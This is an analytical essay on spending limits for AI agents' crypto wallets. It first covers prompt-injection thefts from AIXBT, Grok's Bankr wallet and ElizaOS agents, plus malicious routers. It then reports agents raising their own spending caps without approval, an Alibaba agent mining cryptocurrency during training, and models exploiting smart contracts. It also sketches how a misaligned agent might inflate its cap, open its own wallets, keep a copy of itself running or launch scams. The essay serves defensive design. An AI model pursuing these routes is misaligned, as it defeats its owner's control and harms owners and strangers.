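Ether was worth about $1,900 at the time. A cap of 1 ether per 24 hours would have reduced the loss to about $1,900, or twice that if the cap reset at a fixed time and the attacker withdrew just before and just after it. A cap of 1 ether per transaction would have been weaker, because someone able to queue two replies could presumably have queued 56, each sending 1 ether. Both caps might have been too low for a wallet meant to build model portfolios, which could involve large trades. A better rule would have allowed trades whose proceeds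 return to the wallet and blocked transfers to anyone else.

The team paused the dashboard, moved to new servers and replaced its keys. It was also working on compensation, according to The Defiant's *AI Chatbot @aixbt_agent Scammed for 55.50 ETH, Approximately $100K in Security Incident*.

### Grok's wallet had no one in charge

On 4 May 2026, an attacker got 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet that belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's AI chatbot. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr, a service that trades and sends tokens when people ask it to in a post, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

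CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X. The attacker hid a payment instruction in a coded message. Grok decoded the message and posted the result in a reply that tagged Bankr's bot, which treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens. Grok may only have been solving a puzzle, and the attacker did not need the private key.

The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the crypto taken from the Grok-linked wallet at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr's founder said 80 percent of the funds had been returned, which would leave about $35,000 of the $174,000 missing. The DRB Task Force said the attacker offered to return the money only after the token's community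 had identified him.

According to CryptoSlate, Bankr already offered lists of permitted recipients and a read-only mode. But account owners have to turn these controls on, which they won't do if they don't know they have a wallet, and no one was managing this one. Grok had no purchases to make, so blocking outgoing payments by default would have prevented the entire loss without interfering with any intended work.

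The attacker may also have expanded the wallet's permissions first. BeInCrypto reports that he sent it a Bankr membership token, which unlocked transfers. CryptoSlate says only that he found such a token in the wallet beforehand. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could change what the agent was allowed to do by sending it a token, so a limit tied to membership would also have failed.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies in order to prevent this kind of attack. The developers left out that block when they rewrote the bot, and added a stricter one after the attack. A payment cap in a separate signer or in the account's code would have stayed in place through the rewrite.

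Bankr lost money again about two weeks later. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* reports that attackers took at least $170,000 from 14 wallets and that Bankr promised full compensation. Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, pointed to the interaction between Grok and Bankr's bot as the cause. His evidence was a reply from the bot, which may have been no more reliable than AIXBT's account of its own loss. If he is right, the new block on Grok didn't stop attackers from exploiting that interaction.

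### What a $100 limit would have allowed

The table applies the same three limits to each loss, assuming that the wallet could price the tokens, the attacker couldn't change the limits, and the agent made no more payments than the reports suggest.

| Loss | At most $100 per transaction | At most $100 per 24 hours | Listed payees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, $250,000 to $450,000 | $100 | $100 | nothing |
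| AIXBT, about $100,000 | $200, for two payments | $100 | nothing |
| Grok's wallet, $150,000 to $200,000 | $100 | $100 | nothing |
| 14 Bankr wallets, at least $170,000 | $1,400, for one payment each | $1,400 | nothing |

The per-transaction figures are the least reliable because an attacker who gets $100 has every reason to ask again, while an agent that has made a mistake will probably not repeat it a thousand times. The daily figures hold however often the attacker asks, though an attacker could take twice as much around a fixed reset time. In the last row, each wallet has its own cap, so the total loss grows with the number of wallets an attacker can reach.

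Payee lists do best in the table because none of these agents had a good reason to send large sums to a new address. Such lists would be much less useful for an agent meant to find new sellers.

Owockibot, an agent from the creators of the crypto project Gitcoin, had a treasury to spend on building apps. In early 2026 it leaked the keys to its own wallet, and the experiment ended five days later, MEXC reports. A $100 cap at the signer would not have protected it. Only a small balance or a restricted session key could have limited how much a thief could take.

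### Losses that never make the news

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents lose money or how often limits prevent losses. The cases are few, and they involve agents with a public following or services that run publicly on X. An owner whose agent overpays a data seller by 40 USDC has little reason to tell anyone.

Refused payments are even less visible. If attackers try every week to rob 1,000 agents with a $100 daily cap and 1,000 with no cap, and newspapers report only losses above $100,000, every agent in the news will come from the uncapped group. The headlines would be the same if nobody had ever attacked the capped agents, so an owner can't learn from reported losses whether a cap stops attacks every week or has never faced one.

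Companies occasionally publish cases involving little money. According to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had spent nearly worthless test tokens without permission. Wallet providers could add a great deal to the public record by publishing how many payments their rules refuse and how many of those refusals owners later overturn.

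### Rules in the instructions and rules in the wallet

In November 2024, the developers of a game called Freysa gave an AI agent a pool of ether and instructed it never to give the money away. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to get the agent to release the money. After several hundred failed attempts, one player succeeded and won about $47,000.

The rule against paying was text, which the model had to weigh against whatever the players wrote. The model followed it hundreds of times, but a player needed only one failure to win the prize. A wallet that blocked every outgoing payment would have kept the money in place even if the model had agreed to pay, but it would also have made the game pointless, since players were paying for a chance to win the pool.

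In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied ElizaOS, whose agents together managed more than $25 million. In a controlled experiment, they connected one of these agents to X and to a wallet holding test ether, then posted a reply asking for 0.001 ether, which the agent sent. When they repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, the agent sent real money. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, but this didn't prevent the payments because the model could still trigger them.

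Patlan and colleagues describe what the model works from as a context with four parts,

c = (p, d, k, h),

where *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data such as web pages and posts, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the stored history of earlier conversations. The reply on X was an attack through *d*. Marking outside text as untrusted, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, stopped that attack.

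Because ElizaOS agents can share one memory across several services, an attacker can plant false information there through a conversation on Discord. When a different user later asks the agent on X to send ether, the agent sends it to the attacker. The person who loses the money has never seen the attacker's message.

To test this more broadly, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 150 tasks, including transfers, trades and moving tokens between blockchains, and more than 500 attack cases. They found "significant attack success rates" despite defensive instructions when the attacker had corrupted the stored history. Training the model further to resist such attacks worked much better and kept it useful on single-step tasks. The work dates from early 2025, so its results may not carry over to newer models. But Bankr's losses a year later suggest that some services still let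 a public post trigger a payment.

A spending cap does little against the memory attack, because the user requested the payment and chose the amount, and only the address is wrong. If the user sends 40 USDC to a friend under a 50 USDC cap, the attacker gets all 40. A list of approved payees would catch the substitution as long as the attacker isn't on it. A confirmation screen might also help if the user compares the address with one obtained from the friend rather than from the agent.

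The researchers also considered letting the agent receive money and check balances but not send anything. This would stop the thefts, but the agent could no longer trade or pay.

### When the request changes after the model writes it

A payment can also go wrong when the model has neither made a mistake nor been manipulated. Some developers send their agent's requests through a router, a service that passes messages between the agent and one or more language models. The router can read every message and alter the model's reply, including a request to use the wallet. The harness then carries out a payment that was not in the model's original reply.

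Researchers at the University of California tested 428 AI agent routers, Frances reports in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto*. Nine, about 2 percent, inserted malicious code into tool requests, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet. The team bought access to 28 routers and found the other 400 free in public communities, so the rate may be different for the services that large companies use. It could also be too low, because some routers behaved normally for 50 or more requests before they attacked, and a short test would have missed them.

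Training the model to resist manipulation wouldn't help here, because the router changes the request afterwards. A policy engine at the signer could still refuse the altered payment because of its amount or payee. But routers can also collect private keys that appear in an agent's messages, and a thief with such a key can bypass the signer.

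## Whether spending limits hold against a misaligned agent

The agents in the reported losses had either made a mistake or followed instructions in an outsider's text. A misaligned agent has aims of its own, and it knows the wallet's rules and its owner's habits, which an outside attacker has to guess. It can also behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity.

### The case for limits

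The best argument for spending limits is that they work whatever the agent wants. Suppose the research agent's session key allows 50 USDC in each 24-hour period for 7 days. The account's code adds up the payments and blocks any that would exceed the limit. It would block a 5,000 USDC payment to a computing company whether the agent was acting for its own purposes or had misread an invoice. A more intelligent agent faces the same limit, and even a very capable model has no known way to forge the owner's signature.

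Training and instructions can't give the owner this assurance, because both work by changing what the agent is inclined to do, and in a misaligned agent they have failed. The owner may not notice the failure, because the agent writes the reports the owner reads. The cap limits the agent's spending to 350 USDC in the week even if the owner doesn't notice, so an owner who can afford to lose that much can delegate the work without first deciding whether the agent is trustworthy.

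In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that owners will delegate more work to agents if they can rely on the spending limits, so designers should aim for "maximum safely delegable economic action, not maximum machine discretion". On this view, it is reasonable to give an agent money only if its spending is limited.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent can't alter whatever enforces the limits.
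2. The rules cover every way in which value can leave the owner's control.
3. The agent can't talk anyone with authority into widening the rules.
4. The agent has no other money.

### Caps the agent can raise

An owner can't assume that an agent will leave its spending cap alone. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a commercial agent wallet and asked them only to pay invoices. Nine of the ten raised their own cap without the owner's approval in at least one of twenty runs.

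Whether this counts as misalignment is debatable. An employee who raises his own expense limit to pay the company's bills has a better excuse than one who does it to buy himself a car. But the limit still failed, and an agent that wanted the money for itself would have at least as much reason to raise it.

The result doesn't show how often an owner should expect a model to raise its cap, because a model that did so once counts the same as one that did so in every run. It also doesn't show that the tenth model would never do so. A model that raised its cap in 5 percent of runs would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of not raising it in any of twenty runs.

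A spending cap in a smart-contract account holds against a misaligned agent as long as the owner key is stored out of the agent's reach and the account's code is sound. If the agent found a flaw in that code, it could exceed the cap without the owner key.

### How good models are at finding flaws in contracts

Models have quickly become better at exploiting smart contracts, at least in tests. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models attacked copies of these contracts on a simulated blockchain and together exploited 207 of them, or 51 percent. Because models may have read about older attacks in training, the researchers also looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 such contracts.

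*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the benchmark with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each contract and succeeded on all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money, about 75 percent more than the next-best model.

A second benchmark shows a similar rise. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting known flaws, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026) objects that the best models had probably seen the benchmark's audit reports in training, so some of the score may reflect memory.

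Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided this problem by using 22 attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, none of the 110 attempts succeeded from start to finish.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of 541 past attacks. The best scores were 37.5 percent for detecting flaws and 43.7 percent for exploiting them. The exploitation score measures how much of the original attacker's profit the model obtained, and the researchers had told the models which function was faulty.

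The exploitation scores range from 0 to 100 percent partly because the tests differ. Peng and colleagues required agents to obtain the tokens for an attack themselves, while the original SCONE-bench gave each agent a million simulated coins. Cheng and colleagues tested a newer model, made by the company they work for, and allowed eight attempts. The trend is clearer than any single score, and models released since these tests will probably score higher.

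For a wallet owner, the bigger problem is that these benchmarks use contracts known to be faulty, so their scores don't show how likely a carefully audited account is to have a flaw. Xiao and colleagues also tried two models on 2,849 recently launched token contracts with no known flaws. The models found two profitable flaws, or about one per 1,400 contracts. That rate comes from one attempt per contract by models available in October 2025, so it may be too low for current models. It may also be too high for wallet code, which often gets more scrutiny than a new token.

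A misaligned agent also needs a flaw in the specific contract that restrains it. If thousands of accounts share that contract, outside attackers have been looking for the same flaw with more money at stake. The contract's survival is then some evidence that its code is sound, but an unusual rule written for a single owner has not been tested this way.

The owner can use models to check the code too, but repairing a flaw may be harder than finding it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the best model stopped the original attack while preserving normal use in no more than a quarter of cases. Some contracts can't be repaired because nobody can change their code. This prevents an agent from getting hold of an upgrade key and changing the code itself, but if someone finds a flaw, the owner has to move the money to a new account.

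### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

Spending rules cover only what passes through the wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent that took computing power instead, while researchers at Alibaba were training it to use tools and write code. The company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

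The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred in several training runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers found in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions, which were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

In one instance, the agent connected an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall. The researchers also found it using the company's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened such connections in order to mine, but the Alibaba paper lists the two as separate events and doesn't give mining as the reason for the connection.

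A spending cap of zero would not have stopped the agent from mining, because the mining used Alibaba's computing time and involved no payment from a company wallet. If the agent had also been given a carefully limited wallet, its payment records would have shown no violations.

The case is still weak evidence that agents plan to enrich themselves. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever earns it a higher score. The events followed no clear pattern over time, and the paper doesn't establish that the agent had a lasting aim or any use for the coins. The case does show that an agent can use its owner's computers to make money without being told to, and that the researchers were wrong about what it could reach from its test environment.

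An owner therefore has to limit the agent's other resources separately. The research agent may have access to a cloud computing account, paid databases and unpublished work. Each can lose value in a different way, and wallet rules don't cover any of them. At Alibaba, the useful control was a firewall that monitored network traffic, but the owner of a small agent may not have one.

### An owner who agrees to a higher cap

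A misaligned agent can openly ask for more money. For example, it can do good work for a month, spend its whole allowance and then truthfully report that it could not buy two datasets because the allowance was too small. The owner would see a sensible request from an agent with a good record.

Suppose the agent asks for a 20 percent increase each week, starting from 50 USDC a day. The new cap would be 60 USDC after the first increase, and after *n* increases it would be

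50 × 1.2ⁿ USDC.

The daily cap would pass 5,000 USDC at the 26th weekly increase, after half a year in which no single request looked unusual. An owner who compares each request only with the previous week's cap would never notice the total increase.

The evidence on how owners would respond to approval requests is indirect. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, though people may take more care over money. Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might deceive people into "rubber-stamp approval". A misaligned agent would be better placed to deceive an owner than an outside attacker would be, because it writes the explanation and may know which arguments have worked on that owner before.

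A hard cap in the account's code, with a long delay on any increase, protects the owner here too. Checking a request against something the agent didn't write, such as the seller's own price list, also helps. A second person who doesn't work with the agent could approve increases, although an owner who runs one small agent probably has nobody to ask.

### A new wallet costs nothing

Owners can limit only the wallets they know about. Any program can create an Ethereum account for free and without permission. An agent could do this in less than a second, and the new account would have no spending cap, no list of approved payees and no owner who could revoke the agent's access. Marino and Juels add that agents may learn to use cryptocurrency even if their developers never gave them a wallet.

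The usual reply is that an empty wallet can't pay for a dataset, a server or even the network fee on a transaction. Someone has to put money into it first, so the limits on the original wallet still matter.

The most obvious place for an agent to get money for a wallet of its own is the original wallet. If the owner has set an amount cap but no list of approved payees, the agent can send itself its full allowance every day. The owner's loss stays within the cap, but the expiry date and daily limit no longer apply to the transferred money. A list of approved payees blocks these direct transfers, which is one reason to use one even when the amounts are small.

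An agent may also receive tokens from strangers, as Lobstar Wilde did. Marino and Juels mention Terminal of Truths, an agent whose wallet contained a token called GOAT. The agent promoted GOAT, and its holding rose in value to more than $1 million. Few agents will find such an audience, and this one started with a wallet and tokens that someone had given it.

Attacking contracts earned little when Xiao and colleagues measured it. One model's search of all 2,849 token contracts cost $3,476 and found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulation, an average profit of $109 per flaw. An agent that diverted its full 50 USDC a day would have needed 70 days to pay for that search. It would also have had competition, since within four days of the discovery, a real attacker had used one flaw to take about $1,000, and someone else rescued the money exposed by the other.

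That thin margin dates from October 2025, and costs have been falling. Across four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by 70 percent. An agent that runs on its owner's account with a model provider might not pay for the search at all.

Lawful work could be a simpler source of money. An agent that can write research reports for its owner can presumably sell them to other people for cryptocurrency. The buyer might not know or care that the seller was an AI agent. The owner's spending rules wouldn't apply to these sales, because the money goes straight to the new wallet.

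The reply is therefore right that a free wallet gives an agent no spending power by itself. But this is much less reassuring if the agent has marketable skills, internet access and computing time that someone else pays for. Owners can't prevent an agent from creating addresses, so it makes more sense for them to restrict what it can sell and check what it does when it isn't working on their tasks.

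### What 50 USDC a day can buy

Even if all four assumptions hold, the agent still has 50 USDC a day to spend. The research agent's job includes buying computing time, so its list of approved sellers has to include a company that rents out GPUs. A misaligned agent could rent a GPU at the normal price and use it for its own project. The payment would satisfy every rule, because the wallet can't check how the GPU is used afterwards.

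The time it gets is the money divided by the hourly price. In October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod both listed Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI work, at $3.99 an hour. At that price,

50 ÷ 3.99 ≈ 12.5 hours a day.

Forty agents with the same allowance on one account could together spend 2,000 USDC a day, enough to buy about 501 hours. They would use up the 5,000 USDC after buying about 1,253 hours in two and a half days.

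Other sellers charge more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. IntuitionLabs lists Amazon's price for reserved, prepaid capacity as $5.97. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts most prices for a single H100 without a long contract between $2 and $7. The first row of the table uses $2.50 to represent the low end of that range.

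| Price per GPU-hour | One agent, per day | Forty agents, per day | All 5,000 USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 20 hours | 800 hours | 2,000 hours |
| $3.99 | 12.5 hours | 501 hours | 1,253 hours |
| $4.50 | 11.1 hours | 444 hours | 1,111 hours |
| $5.97 | 8.4 hours | 335 hours | 838 hours |

Rising GPU rents have reduced the computing time an agent can buy under an unchanged spending limit. H100 rents rose 35 percent between January and October 2026, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites another data company's finding that rents rose from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3 by August. If prices fell by half, the same limit would buy twice as much computing time.

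One agent can't do much with 12.5 hours of H100 time a day. Running a single H100 all day at $3.99 an hour costs about $96, almost twice the agent's cap, and training a large model takes thousands of such chips. Forty agents that pooled their allowances could keep 20 H100s running, enough for a more serious project, but only for two and a half days. A cap of 50 USDC a day on the whole account would limit all forty together to 12.5 hours a day.

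But some harmful actions cost little enough to fit within the cap. Suppose the agent wants to keep a copy of itself running after its project ends. If the copy uses a language model over the internet, it needs only a small ordinary server. At Nebius's new prices, a server with two virtual processors and 8 gibibytes of memory costs 6.6 cents an hour, or about $1.58 a day. The agent's daily allowance would cover 31 such servers, not counting storage or language model fees.

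The owner could lower the cap to 5 USDC, but then the agent couldn't buy a dataset for 10. Any allowance that covers the job also covers other purchases at the same price. To catch misuse, the owner must compare the computing time bought with the results delivered. If a report should take two hours of GPU time and the agent buys twelve every day, the owner can see from the bills that something is wrong, even though each payment follows the rules. An agent that took only one extra hour would be much harder to catch.

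### Harm to people other than the owner

A cap on the owner's wallet also doesn't limit what strangers can lose. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives AI agents new ways to do harm. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent creates a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Creating the contract might cost only a network fee, well within a cap of 50 USDC a day, but the victims could lose thousands.

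Marino and Juels list "autonomy" as one of three kinds of danger, meaning that no bank or government can reliably stop or undo an agent's transactions. A contract can also keep doing harm after its creator is gone. Even if the owner of the agent in their example revoked its key, the pyramid scheme could still take money from new victims.

"Anonymity" means that blockchain addresses don't carry names. Investigators might find the fraudulent contract but be unable to connect it to a particular agent, so the agent could keep creating more. They might not be able to tell whether an agent or a person was responsible. Marino and Juels point out that this would make it hard to measure how much harm agents cause.

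Their third heading, "automaticity", concerns contracts that pay as soon as a condition is met. Someone who does not trust an anonymous buyer can still rely on the contract to pay, so an agent could more easily recruit helpers, including for crimes. Some helpers might sell the agent ordinary services, such as computing time, without knowing it was an AI. A cap limits how quickly an agent can fund such an offer, but money already in the contract could still be paid out after the owner has stopped the agent.

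Human criminals already use contracts that nobody can stop and addresses that are hard to trace, so an agent could plausibly do the same. The recruitment argument is more speculative, because a contract can check a payment on its own blockchain but depends on a person or service to report events elsewhere, and that reporter may refuse to cooperate or may be dishonest.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that the dangers would be smaller wherever existing controls work. Exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and investigators can use the public ledger to help trace payments. They also acknowledge that some may consider fears of misaligned AI exaggerated, or see these as familiar crypto crimes committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate at a much larger scale than people and may develop intermediate goals, such as acquiring money, that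 nobody gave them.

The October freezes after the Binance theft support the first objection, but that theft was public. An agent that quietly traded ether to pay for computing time would probably not attract the same attention. The claim that the dangers are entirely new is harder to defend, though whether a loss is of a new kind matters little to an owner or a victim.

Marino and Juels propose four kinds of remedy. Before releasing agents, developers would test whether they tend to create fraudulent contracts or hide transactions, and whether they can start using cryptocurrency without help. Wallets and blockchains would add controls for agents, including spending limits, human signatures, reversible transactions and off switches for the contracts that agents create. Exchanges and others would monitor the blockchain for signs of agent activity. Platforms that can freeze funds would require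 proof, such as a fingerprint or face scan, that a human approved any unusual payment.

The tests before release are the most useful against a misaligned agent because they don't depend on finding its wallets later, but they can miss an agent that behaves differently once it is in use. The special controls have a more basic problem. Marino and Juels want to apply them only to agents, so that ordinary cryptocurrency users don't object, but when discussing anonymity they argue that nobody can reliably tell the two apart. The controls would work for agents whose owners register them but would miss an agent that had opened its own account.

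Owners can follow part of this advice now by blocking the agent's key from creating contracts or calling any that aren't on an approved list. The research agent could still buy data as before, but it couldn't launch a pyramid scheme from the owner's account.

### Each limit against each kind of agent

The table assumes the agent can't change the limit directly. The last column covers an agent that knows the rules and has time to study them.

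| Limit | Erring agent | Manipulated agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | catches large slips, such as a misplaced decimal point | reduces each theft, but the attacker can ask again | weak, because the agent can divide a large payment into small ones |
| Amount per day | limits repeated mistakes | limits losses until the owner reacts | limits spending from this wallet, but the agent can use the full amount every day |
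| Total for the whole account | stops many agents from repeating the same mistake | stops one malicious page from emptying the account through many agents | stops agents from combining their allowances, but doesn't count outside income |
| List of payees | blocks payments to a wrong address that isn't listed | strong, unless the attacker is on the list | blocks transfers to the agent's own wallet, but not misuse of what listed sellers supply |
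| List of contracts and functions | blocks operations the agent doesn't need | blocks token approvals and unfamiliar contracts | blocks the same operations, unless the agent finds a flaw in the code |
| Expiry date | ends access that the owner forgot about | ends the attacker's access through this key | ends access to this wallet, but not to money the agent has already moved |
| Owner's approval | works if the mistake is visible in the request | weak if the request looks ordinary | weak, because the agent writes the request and knows the owner |
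| Small separate balance | limits the total loss | limits the total loss, unless the owner refills the account | limits what the owner can lose from the wallet, but not stolen computing time or harm to strangers |
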